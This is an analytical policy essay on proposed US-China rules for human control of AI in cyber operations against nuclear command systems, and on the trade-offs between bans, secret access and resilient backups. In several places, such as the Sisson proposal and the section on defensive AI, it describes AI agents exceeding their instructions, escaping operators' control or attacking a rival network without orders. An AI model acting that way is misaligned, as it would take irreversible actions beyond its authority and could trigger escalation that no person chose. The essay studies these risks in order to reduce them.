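In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a much narrower rule. Both are members of an unofficial US-China dialogue that Brookings, a Washington think tank, has run with Tsinghua University since 2019. Brookings published their proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Reuters described them in a report in the Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

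Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on a rival country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country it attacked might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack, and might have only minutes to decide.

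Sisson's proposal fits a distinction she drew in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier publication from the same dialogue. She separated crises that begin with a deliberate government decision to disrupt or destroy something from those that begin with an accidental or unauthorised act. A human-only rule deals with the accidental and unauthorised acts.

Jiang asked for explicit red lines barring AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two governments could otherwise sign the same agreement but allow their AI systems very different amounts of autonomy.

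Such a definition must specify how much the human has to do. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant who responded to Sisson's earlier paper, observed that human control often amounts to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an attack that software has already prepared would satisfy a weak definition. The dialogue's record suggests that shared definitions take time to develop. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) consists of parallel American and Chinese lists. The two teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

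Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing US-China military hotline works well enough. According to Reuters, she points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Such a delay would matter most after an accident on the Chinese side, when Beijing would have to explain itself within minutes.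 A new line would help little unless both governments authorised its operators in advance to pass on a first message.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has proposed a pledge that falls between the narrow and general bans. In his comment on Sisson's earlier paper, he suggested that the US and China pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. The pledge would forbid an AI attack even if a president ordered it, but would not cover attacks that don't use AI.

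### The appeal of the narrow rule

Under the narrow ban, governments would give up attacks that they never wanted. A state that plans to disable an enemy's command system in wartime can sign it and keep the plan. A state that would never do this but worries about what its software might do can also sign.

A human-only rule also deals with attacks that deterrence can't prevent. Fear of retaliation may stop a president from ordering an attack on Russian or Chinese nuclear command, but it can't stop an AI agent whose operators don't know what it is doing. Only the people who build, instruct and supervise the system can prevent an unordered attack, and the rule gives them a clear duty.

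A government would benefit from that duty even if its rival ignored the agreement, but a state that kept a general ban while its rival cheated would give up an option its rival still had. Perkovich and Levite made a similar point in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), before the current generation of AI agents existed. They urged the United States and China to take risk-reducing steps at once, without waiting for each other. Levite and colleagues proposed internal reviews of cyber operations, which a government could carry out alone and in secret. The reviews would include a check that each operation stays within an authorised chain of command.

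The narrow ban may also be easier politically, because it extends the principle of human control over nuclear use, which Biden and Xi endorsed in 2024. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have better prospects than other agreements on either AI or nuclear weapons. However, neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang.

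The rule would still have drawbacks. Human approval takes time, and commanders who expect a fast cyber conflict may want software that can strike back at once. They would have to keep that software from attacking anything connected to nuclear command, so they would need to know where those connections are.

### The proposals compared

In this table, "not covered" means that the proposal would leave the act as it is now.

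| Proposal | Spying | Cyberattacks without AI | Physical attacks | Attacks a government orders | States it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | Banned if by cyber intrusion | Banned | Not covered | Banned if cyber | United States, Russia, China |
| Levite and colleagues, main option | Cyber spying banned in core systems | Banned in core systems | Not covered | Banned if cyber and in core systems | United States, China |
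| Future of Life Institute | Banned if it uses AI | Probably banned | Only pre-emptive strikes that AI starts | Banned if cyber | The five permanent Security Council members, later all nuclear states |
| Iore | Banned against key people and procedures | Banned | Banned | Banned | Mainly the United States, Russia and China |
| Kahl | Unclear | Not covered | Unclear if they use AI | Banned if they use AI | United States, China |
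| Sisson | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed | United States, China |
| Jiang | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear if an autonomous weapon carries them out | Allowed | United States, China |

Only Iore's treaty comes close to a general ban on all attacks. The proposals by Danzig and by Levite and colleagues would apply regardless of who orders an attack or whether AI is involved, but they cover only cyber operations.

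The proposals differ on which attacks they would forbid. Suppose a general orders a hacking unit to cut a rival's launch communications on the first night of a war, and the unit uses no AI. Danzig and Iore would forbid this, as would the main option in the Carnegie paper if the link belonged to the core, but Kahl, Sisson and Jiang would not. If the unit used an AI model to find its way in, Kahl's pledge would also forbid the attack, while Sisson and Jiang would still allow it because a human gave the order.

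In the next case, the spying agent strays into a missile-warning network and disables a monitoring program there. Sisson and Jiang wrote their rules for this kind of event. Danzig's agreement would also cover it, whatever the agent's instructions were, because the agent intruded into a warning system.

Almost none of the proposals would cover Ukraine's AI-guided drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars, which were physical, ordered by people and carried out by a state without nuclear weapons. Iore's treaty would forbid them only if states like Ukraine joined. Su and colleagues warn that AI is giving technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger opponent's systems. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would do nothing to stop them. Levite and colleagues suggested the two governments could also promise to control proxies,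 hackers on their territory and allies over whom they have considerable influence. The American experts stressed the shared interest in this, but the Chinese experts doubted it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

### The attack that a government orders

The main objection to the narrow ban is that it permits attacks ordered by a government, which may be the more dangerous kind. A government that orders an attack on a nuclear command system will probably time it to fit its other military moves, so the victim might see its communications fail just as enemy bombers take off. The victim would then face the same use-them-or-lose-them pressure as before.

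Reserving these attacks for humans might look like approval of them. The agreement's drafters could prevent this by stating that nothing in the text makes an attack ordered by a human lawful or acceptable.

Supporters of the narrow ban can reply that someone at least judges whether an ordered attack should go ahead. Officials can ask what the target is connected to, warn the president that the enemy may misread the attack, and call it off. Nobody does any of this before an unordered attack, which could happen during a tense but peaceful week when neither government has any reason to risk a war. If it led to nuclear use, millions could die because of an operation that no leader had chosen. Preventing this would be worthwhile even if ordered attacks remained a danger.

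This reply is sound, but how much the narrow ban would achieve depends on how often AI systems would attack nuclear command without orders, compared with how often governments would order such attacks. Sisson wrote in her earlier paper that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of any broad category of AI-powered military crisis.

The value of the rule also depends on what "initiate" means. A commander might tell an AI system to disrupt military communications across a region, and the system might pick a relay that also carries nuclear orders. A person would have approved the campaign without deciding to attack that relay. If approving the campaign counts as initiating the attack, the narrow ban would not cover one of the most likely kinds of accident, since nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. A stricter rule would require a person to approve each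 target and to know of any link to nuclear command. It would prevent more accidents, but militaries would find it harder to accept.

A government whose AI attacked without orders would want to tell the victim that nobody had chosen to attack, because this message has the best chance of calming the victim. But it would also be admitting a breach of the agreement. If the government claimed instead that a general had given the order, it would stay within the rules but frighten the victim much more. An agreement would therefore need to treat prompt confessions leniently, or governments would have a reason to withhold the truth when it was most needed.

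States could narrow the gap between the two bans by adding the approval rule that Levite and colleagues considered. No AI system could begin an attack on a nuclear command system, and only a country's senior leaders could order one. Together, these rules would stop more attacks than the human-only rule alone, including some that a regional commander might order without understanding the nuclear risk. A president or a party leader could still order an attack, and some strategists think they should be able to.

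## The case for keeping the option to attack

Strategists who want to keep the option to attack start with a scenario in which deterrence has failed, an enemy is about to launch nuclear weapons, and no diplomacy will stop it. They argue that if American hackers could block some of the launch orders, more Americans would die under a treaty that forbade them to try.

### Limiting the damage

Damage limitation means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear weapons before they launch or arrive, to reduce the harm they could do. Bombing a silo removes one missile, whereas interfering with a command system could delay dozens. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call command systems a particularly attractive target for this reason, although they think attacking them is dangerous.

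Suppose an enemy has 20 missiles that can reach the United States, and each would kill 300,000 people. An attack on the enemy's command and control that kept half of them on the ground would save three million lives. If the enemy had 1,000 missiles, the same success rate would leave 500, which is enough to destroy the country. The argument for keeping the option is therefore strongest when the enemy's arsenal is small.

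There is also a moral argument. If deterrence fails and a government can't attack weapons or command posts, its remaining nuclear targets are mostly cities. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that striking cities at that point looks militarily useless and morally odious. But command posts are often in or near cities, as in Washington and Beijing, so bombing them would also kill many civilians, while a cyberattack on them would not.

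Blocking launch orders only delays a launch. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would seriously plan to disable a command system without also striking the nuclear weapons it controls. The enemy would repair its networks, assume that an attack was coming and hurry to launch whatever it could. The repairs would also make much of the attacker's intelligence obsolete, so the attacker would get only one chance.

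The benefit therefore depends on whether the attacker can find and destroy the weapons during the delay. Long and Green (2014) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that this is more feasible than most analysts believe, because the United States had considerable success tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press similarly argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors have made nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Press also wrote the warnings about command systems and crisis instability described earlier, so he evidently doesn't think an attack is safe just because it could work.

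If a state has predelegated launch authority to its commanders, cutting them off may cause the launches the attack was supposed to prevent. An attacker would need to know the state's predelegation rules in advance, and states guard them closely.

### Deterrence, allies and North Korea

Some strategists also expect the option to make war less likely. South Korea and Japan depend on an American promise to defend them, even if North Korea could destroy American cities in response. They may doubt that a president would risk Los Angeles to save Seoul. If the United States could stop most of North Korea's missiles, the president would risk less by keeping the promise, and both the allies and North Korea would have more reason to believe it.

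Matthew Kroenig, a leading defender of damage limitation, makes a general version of this argument in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run greater risks in a crisis, so its opponent is more likely to back down. In an earlier study of 52 crisis outcomes, he found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. That study compared warhead numbers, so it can't show that being able to disable command systems has the same effect.

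US policy has long left room for damage limitation. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on emerging technologies (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), cites the historian Francis Gavin's observation that the United States has never truly accepted that an adversary's nuclear weapons should deter it. The Obama administration's 2013 guidance on nuclear employment required "significant counterforce capabilities". The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy set a goal of limiting damage in regional conflicts, partly by finding and targeting mobile missiles. Neither passage names command systems as a target. South Korea has been more open about its plans, which include striking North Korean missiles before launch and hitting the North's leadership in retaliation.

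North Korea is the usual example because its arsenal is small and its cyber defences are probably weak. In 2016, Gartzke and Lindsay wrote that it had only a dozen or so bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. It has since built more warheads and tested missiles with the range to reach the United States. This gives Washington more reason to want a way to block launches, but also makes an attack less likely to stop them all.

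A cyberattack may also tempt governments because they might expect the victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly weakened the victim's nuclear forces. Trinkunas and Lin describe this concern. An attacker that is right can limit damage without starting a nuclear war, but if it is wrong, its attack causes the war it was preparing for.

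### What the United States has tried

The best evidence that the United States planned to attack nuclear command systems comes from the early Cold War. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that American planners ranked nuclear command centres among their "time urgent" targets. Top commanders wanted the option of striking Soviet nuclear forces and command systems first if intelligence showed that the Soviet Union was preparing a surprise attack. These were plans to physically destroy buildings and equipment.

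There is much weaker evidence for Canopy Wing, an American programme of the early 1980s that allegedly aimed to interfere with Soviet command systems. The published details come from East German intelligence. Gartzke and Lindsay, citing a 2014 article by the historian Benjamin Fischer, write that an East German officer obtained classified documents on it, allegedly from a source in NATO. The documents reportedly described:

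- jamming Soviet communications just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not retaliate;
- short-circuiting equipment with microscopic carbon fibres;
- destroying hardened command bunkers with precision weapons;
- using computer-simulated voices to replace real orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines with false ones.

Gartzke and Lindsay infer the programme was meant to support a pre-emptive NATO strike, but they call its details sketchy. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, also describe the programme as alleged, and say the Soviet Union may have fixed the weaknesses in its strategic nuclear forces by the mid-1980s. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, quotes Warsaw Pact officials who said the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". This suggests the officials took the documents seriously, but it doesn't show that the techniques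 would have worked.

The North Korean case is more recent and concerns missiles, not a command system. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many test launches then failed, but the newspaper also quoted experts who thought manufacturing errors or incompetence could explain the failures. Lindsay writes only that the United States "may have" conducted such operations, and Green and Long again call them "alleged". Even if the reports are true, sabotaging a test in peacetime is much easier than stopping many missiles at once in a war.

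The United States has shown that it will use cyber operations against nuclear facilities. According to Trinkunas and Lin, it acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear sites. Most analysts also believe the United States and Israel were responsible for Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. Neither operation attacked the command system of a nuclear-armed state. Gartzke and Lindsay call it reasonable to assume that the United States has added cyber operations to its older plans against command systems, but this is an inference.

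### A weapon that can't be shown

Gartzke and Lindsay's main objection to these operations is that secret access to a command system could make war more likely even if the target never finds it. They start from the point that a state can show off its nuclear missiles without making them much less dangerous, which isn't true of cyber operations. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, because knowing about a missile does little to help an enemy stop it.

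Cyber access usually depends on the rival not knowing about it. To prove it could block launch orders, a government would have to reveal enough for its rival to find the weakness and fix it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the flaws it used were patched within weeks of its discovery. A vaguer warning would protect the access, but the rival would probably take it for a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

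A simple game with invented numbers shows how this could lead to war. Two states are in a crisis, and each can stand firm or back down. If only one backs down, it loses 10 and the other gains 10. If both back down, neither gains or loses anything. If both stand firm, they fight a nuclear war. Let L be a state's loss in that war, and q the chance it gives to the other side backing down. Standing firm is worth 10q − L(1 − q) on average, and backing down is worth −10(1 − q). Standing firm is therefore better if:

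q > 1 − 10/L

If war would cost each state 100, each should stand firm only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will back down. Now suppose that one state, the hacker, breaks into the other's launch network:

1. The hacker secretly gains the ability to block most of the target's launches. It now expects to lose 30 in a war, so it needs to be only about 67% sure that the target will back down.
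2. The hacker's leaders put that chance at 75%. Without the access they would have backed down, but now they stand firm.
3. The target still believes that war would cost the hacker 100. It is 95% sure that the hacker will back down, so it stands firm too.
4. The hacker could prove that it has the access. The target would then become less confident and might back down, but it would also repair its network, which would raise the hacker's expected loss to 100 again. The hacker therefore says nothing.
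5. Neither state backs down, and they go to war.

Both states act sensibly on what they know, and the target would have conceded if it had known the truth. The hacking state only has to find nuclear war less terrible than before, without wanting one or expecting to escape unharmed. In a real crisis, standing firm would raise the risk of war without making it certain, but the same misunderstanding would lead both states to take more risk. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a formal model of this kind in *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*.

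Secret access to nuclear command and control can also mislead allies. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that an ally may provoke an enemy because it trusts a nuclear protector whose weapons have secretly stopped working. If the protector has the secret access instead, the risks it takes may alarm its allies, who don't know why it is so confident. This weakens the claim that keeping the option to attack reassures allies.

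Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens if the target discovers the intrusion, or wrongly thinks it has found one:

| What the target knows | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence works normally | Highest risk of war, because only the attacker knows the true balance |
| Detects an intrusion but can't remove it | The attacker may gain from a bluff, or the target may strike early | The attacker may win concessions, or the target may strike early |
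| Detects an intrusion and believes it has removed it | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

The target faces use-them-or-lose-them pressure only in the middle row, where it knows that something is wrong. Gartzke and Lindsay think this discovery might also lead it to compromise, because it learns that it is weaker than it thought. They consider undetected access more dangerous, because the target has no reason to be careful.

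This argument is theoretical, and no known crisis has tested it. Schneider and colleagues note that no large database of cyber operations against nuclear command systems exists. Lindsay later listed 21 ways cyber operations could contribute to nuclear escalation and judged the commitment problem the most dangerous, but he stressed that all of them are very unlikely.

### How defenders of the option can reply

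Green and Long argue that a government can sometimes show what a capability does without giving it away, by hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed it false information about the technology. The CIA concluded in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft.

Green and Long advise governments deciding whether to reveal a secret capability to consider how easily the enemy could respond and whether another capability could do the same job. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. The interception method was not unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, concludes that states are more likely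 to reveal a capability if they might be able to duplicate it and the enemy may struggle to counter it.

By this test, access to a nuclear command system is a poor candidate for disclosure, because it is hard to replace and the target has strong reason to fix the vulnerability quickly. Green and Long call concealment the obvious choice for Canopy Wing. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said of American policy in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." A concealed capability may limit damage in a war, but it can't do much to deter an enemy or reassure an ally beforehand.

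AI might change this calculation. If it made new weaknesses quick to find, a government could reveal one and still expect to have others. But the target could use AI to find and fix the same weaknesses, so it isn't clear which side would benefit.

Defenders of the option to attack can also point to the value of a reputation for hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such a reputation may make a country's rivals generally more cautious. A North Korean leader who has read about Stuxnet and the failed missile tests might doubt his own weapons even without proof of tampering. In the game, that doubt would lower the target's confidence from 95%, perhaps enough to make it back down. But Gartzke and Lindsay expect most states to underestimate their vulnerability, and a leader who doubts his weapons may give subordinates advance authority to launch instead of backing down.

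Another reply is that secret access can't embolden leaders who don't know they have it. The United States keeps such capabilities in tightly restricted programmes, and Green and Long say very few officials have a complete picture of them. Participants in classified war games may learn only that some unexplained capability exists, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". But because of this secrecy, a president may first hear about the access in the middle of a crisis, with little time to ask how reliable it is, and may trust it too much.

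The most direct argument is that the option may still be worth the risk. Despite his warnings, Lindsay writes in *Digital Strangelove* that it may be "completely reasonable, or even desirable" to have such options in case deterrence fails. He wants leaders to weigh the benefits against the increased risk that these options will themselves cause deterrence to fail.

Whether secret access to an enemy's nuclear command and control is worth keeping depends on how much it would reduce deaths in a nuclear war and how much it would raise the chance of one. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill ten million of a country's people, and that the access would cut this to five million. If a crisis has a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected number of deaths is 100,000 without the access and 50,000 with it. But if having the access raises the chance of war to 3%, the expected number is 150,000.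 An option that halves the deaths is worth keeping only if it less than doubles the chance of war. This calculation leaves out deaths in the enemy's country, and counting them would make the option look worse.

Nobody can estimate either number with much confidence. Lindsay stresses that secretly gaining control of a nuclear command system is hard, because it requires years of reconnaissance, detailed knowledge of the equipment and good predictions of how its operators would respond. An attack that would probably fail would save few lives, but leaders who overestimated its chances could still take the same risks in a crisis as leaders whose access really worked.

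The secrecy argument applies much less to bombing. A government can plan to bomb an enemy's command posts without entering its networks, and the enemy can know about the plan without being able to stop it. Cyber access takes months or years to prepare, so keeping that option means breaking in during peacetime. A state could therefore accept a ban on cyber intrusions into nuclear command systems and still be able to attack them physically in a war. It would give up the capability most likely to create the misunderstanding that Gartzke and Lindsay describe, although physical attacks would still pressure the victim to use its weapons early.

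Even governments that want to keep cyber access have a selfish reason to support the narrow ban, because an AI agent that attacked a command system without orders could alert the enemy and destroy access that had taken years to obtain.

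## The case for protecting the systems instead of relying on a ban

A government that values secret access to a rival's command system could sign a general ban and keep the access, and the rival might never find out. One response is to build a command system that can survive an attack, so that a country's safety doesn't depend on an opponent's promise.

Protection also covers dangers that a treaty can't prevent. A backup radio link, for example, is useful no matter what has disabled the main one. No agreement with Moscow would have prevented the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from a training tape and a faulty chip. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not bind North Korea, and it could not stop an AI agent that had already escaped its operators' control.

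### How backups give leaders time

In Ellsberg's model, damage to a command system raises L2, the loss from being struck first, which lowers the threshold for striking first. Good backups limit the rise in L2. In the earlier example, a government that put the chance of attack at 69% stopped waiting when an intruder disabled its communications and the threshold fell from 80% to about 60%. If backup links had held L2 to 105 instead of 133, the threshold would have been about 76% and the government would have kept waiting. A rival that knew about the backups would also have less to gain from attacking.

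The backups need to differ from one another. Suppose a state has four links for sending a launch order, and an attack has a 30% chance of cutting each one. If the failures are independent, all four fail less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). But if all four run the same software, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has found a flaw that stops them all, the chance of losing every link is almost 6%. Adding a fifth link with the same software would only reduce that chance to a little over 5%.

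The same reasoning applies to satellites. Hays recounts that General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command, called the main American missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is now putting sensors on more satellites in several orbits, so an attacker would have to disable many more satellites to blind the United States.

Using separate kinds of sensors also makes deception harder. A hacker who plants false missiles in the satellite data has to plant matching ones in the radar data, or officers will see the mismatch. But an attacker who wants to hide a real launch, or delay its confirmation, may need to disable only one of the two. And in some directions there may be no second source to check. Hays notes that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which left it more exposed to missiles from the south. In 2021, China tested a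 partly orbital weapon that could approach from that direction.

A system degrades gracefully if damage makes it slower or less precise but doesn't stop it. Hays wants American planners to value this above speed. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning of what can happen when automation leaves people too little time to think. In a nuclear command system, graceful degradation might mean that crews can pass orders by hand after their computers fail, or that a warning centre can work with half its sensors. A president who has lost part of the system but can still reach the submarines has time to find out what happened.

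### Using AI to find intruders

AI could help defenders by spotting unusual activity on a network. Hays expects it could also reroute messages around a jammed or hacked link and restore service faster than people can. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is developing autonomous software agents to defend important military networks.

Finding more intruders could calm leaders or frighten them, depending on when detection begins. As the earlier example showed, an intrusion discovered in a crisis is much less alarming to a government that often finds harmless spying. Officials who used a detector to catch spies every month in peacetime would learn that an intruder seldom means war, and they could remove intruders before a crisis. But if they first switched the detector on during a crisis, they might find years of old intrusions at once, which could look like a coordinated attack.

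Defensive AI would need limits of its own. An agent that followed an intruder back into a rival's network and disabled something there would have carried out an attack that nobody ordered. An attacker who corrupted an AI intrusion detector might cause it to mistake a healthy launch link for an infected one and shut the link down. A state could reduce both risks by confining these agents to its own networks and requiring a person to approve any step that cuts a nuclear connection.

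### Giving up launch on warning

Backups help less if the war plan still expects a president to decide before the first warhead lands. Under such a plan, known as launch on warning, false data could lead to nuclear war within half an hour. Blair's proposals for delayed retaliation are appealing because if leaders planned to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions, a hacker who faked a missile attack would cause half an hour of terror but probably not a launch.

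The main objection to waiting is that the United States could lose its land-based missiles. An enemy that knew they would stay in their silos might be more tempted to destroy them. Submarines largely answer this objection, as long as an order can still reach them after an attack has destroyed Washington. Giving up launch on warning therefore depends on the other protections. It would suit a country with hidden submarines and several ways to reach them much better than a country with a few missiles and one command bunker.

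A rival can't verify a promise not to launch on warning, but the country making it benefits even if nobody believes it, because its own false alarms become less dangerous. The country could keep the ability to launch on warning but stop planning to use it. The military would resist this less, but frightened advisers could still offer the option to a president in a crisis.

Ending launch on warning would not stop leaders from striking before any warning of incoming missiles if they thought their command system was about to fail. Blair therefore also wanted to rule out first use.

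### Why the shape of the network matters

Schneider argues that researchers have overlooked how the design of a nuclear network affects what hackers can do to it. She treats satellites, data centres, command posts and bombers as nodes, joined by links such as cables and radio channels. Her argument draws on percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks stay connected or break up as they lose nodes and links. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them can keep working after losing many nodes, while one built around a few large hubs may collapse after losing one or two.

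She combines this with the question of whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network:

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Separate from conventional forces | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

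The risk of a deliberate first strike comes from the attacker's confidence that it will succeed. If all of a country's launch orders pass through two buildings used for nothing else, an enemy that can disable both may believe it can strike first and escape retaliation. If the orders can travel through many nodes and routes, the enemy can't be sure that its attack will work.

If one large data centre serves both an air force and missile warning, an attack meant only to blind the air force can cause the inadvertent escalation described earlier. If they share hundreds of small nodes, losing any one of them matters less, but the network becomes so complicated that its operators may not foresee what a fault will do. Schneider expects accidents to be the greater danger in such a network.

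Modern warning networks collect data from many sensors, so an attack on one does little damage, but they send much of that data to a few processing centres. Schneider considers several ways to attack such a centre. Hackers could cut its power or cooling, but generators and manual backups should soon restore it, so this would mainly help an enemy ready to strike at once. They could attack its cables and radio links, but this often requires physical access or a position near the transmitter. Or they could feed the centre false data, which she considers perhaps the most dangerous of the three.

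False data is dangerous partly because it can destroy trust in accurate data. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Schneider recalls her first job as a young US Air Force officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When a track appeared to move south, a more experienced colleague explained that only a few sensors were working at that hour and they tended to fail in a particular way. She could ignore that track and still trust the rest of the screen. With today's huge number of sensors, she thinks she would have to believe all of the data or none of it. She worries that AI may make this worse, because its developers design it to make users confident in its answers.

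Schneider calls command nodes the most dangerous vulnerabilities but attacks on data the most dangerous operations. These claims are consistent if she means that losing the command nodes would be worse but is much less likely, because those nodes are very hard to hack. An attack on data is easier, and it only needs to confuse the people who rely on the system.

Schneider's table is a set of hypotheses that she cannot test on nuclear cases because, as she says in the interview, nobody has yet seen a cyberattack lead a state to use nuclear weapons. She also cites the internet's ability to survive the random loss of many nodes, but an attacker would look for the nodes that matter most. A network that seems to have hundreds of independent parts may still depend on one supplier's chip or one navigation system. Schneider recognises this danger, which makes the number of nodes a poor measure of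 a network's safety.

### What Schneider recommends

Schneider argues that states worried about deliberate escalation have two main choices. They can build several overlapping centres for intelligence and command, which is the safest and most expensive option. Or they can keep a few centres and defend them heavily, which costs less but depends entirely on the defenders. In either case, she wants states to check their supply chains and avoid relying on a single piece of software or navigation system. She also wants distributed networks and manual procedures, so that a damaged system loses its functions gradually.

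Each additional command post adds people who could send an order, so a state that wants tight control over its weapons has good reason to keep the number small. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Schneider suggests that such a state could add communication routes instead, for example by linking the same few posts through both satellites and ground radio. This looks like the most useful part of her advice, because it makes orders harder to block without giving anyone else the authority to issue them.

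She also stresses training, because operators can learn where a system's weaknesses are even if those weaknesses can't all be removed. An officer who knows that a certain sensor often fails is less likely to mistake its failure for the start of a war.

### NTI's proposals and the fail-safe review

NTI would not choose between protection and restraint. A study group of former officials, retired military leaders and experts, which it convened in 2016, concluded that no nuclear-armed state could assume its digital components were free of tampering. The group thought technical security measures were essential but could not provide enough confidence by themselves. NTI's 2023 paper on the United States and Russia therefore puts a promise not to interfere alongside five other proposals:

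- separate nuclear systems from conventional and civilian ones where possible;
- improve the security of nuclear systems, including through fail-safe reviews;
- communicate more in times of tension;
- require the leader who can order nuclear use to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's deterrent;
- stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks.

NTI's security proposal would change how governments buy equipment by making digital security and reliability count alongside cost, schedule and performance, even if a system has to give up some useful functions. New digital equipment would have to meet a clear standard before it entered service, which is demanding for a military that wants its new networks quickly.

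Under the communication proposal, the two countries would also share data on missile and space launches, so that officers could check a suspicious signal against a list of known launches. The American and Russian presidents agreed in 2000 to open a centre in Moscow for a similar purpose, staffed around the clock by both countries. Disputes over taxes and legal liability, along with Russian objections to US missile defence, stalled the project, and an attempt to revive it in 2009 also failed. NTI now suggests a virtual centre that China could join. This could help officers recognise a satellite launch that looks like an attack, but a country is unlikely to announce a real attack through it.

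NTI says that a state might make an exception to the proposal on retaliation and keep the option of a nuclear response to a cyberattack that severely damages its nuclear command or warning systems. The threat might deter some attackers. But a victim that has just lost its sensors would struggle to tell who attacked it, and an AI agent that acts without orders can't be deterred. Better backups would give the victim less reason to carry out the threat.

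The United States has taken up one of NTI's ideas. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 requires the secretary of defense to set up an independent advisory committee to review the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems. NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022) explains that the Biden administration announced the review in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 and said it would cover nuclear command and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set a precedent in the early 1990s when he asked Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an independent committee on safeguards in the nuclear command system. NTI called for Congress to oversee the new review and support its key results.

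The Federal Advisory Committee on Nuclear Failsafe and Risk Reduction has finished its work, and NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists its undated final report. A review like this could fill a gap that Schneider describes in her interview. Each weapon has to meet its own cybersecurity requirements, but she doubts that anyone is responsible for checking how it connects to everything else.

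### Strength that nobody can see

Protection works best in a crisis if the enemy knows about it. A country can safely show some of it: rivals can watch command aircraft fly and count new satellites, and they know that some submarines are at sea even if they can't find them. But a detailed account of its cyber defences would help the next intruder. Schneider notes that a state that relies on defending a few centres will find it hard to prove that the defence works.

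An attacker may remain confident after its access has stopped working. If defenders quietly remove hidden software from a launch network, their country is safer if war comes, but the rival's leaders may still take risks because they expect to block a launch. The defenders could tell the rival that they found the software, but this would reveal something about how they look for it. Visible protection, such as extra satellites and command aircraft, may therefore do more to discourage a first strike than equally effective work on code.

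Leaders may also find it hard to trust their own defences. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a rival has hidden software in their network, and a search would find it 70% of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. A second search with a different method could bring it down to about 2%, but repeating the first search might miss the same software again. Searches can never remove all doubt, so officials need a plan for operating a system they don't fully trust.

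Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge progress. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, quotes a report on an earlier classified review of the cyber defences of American nuclear command. Officials briefed the Pentagon's top leaders on the results, and the report says this led to much more attention to the problem. The added attention doesn't show that anyone fixed the weaknesses.

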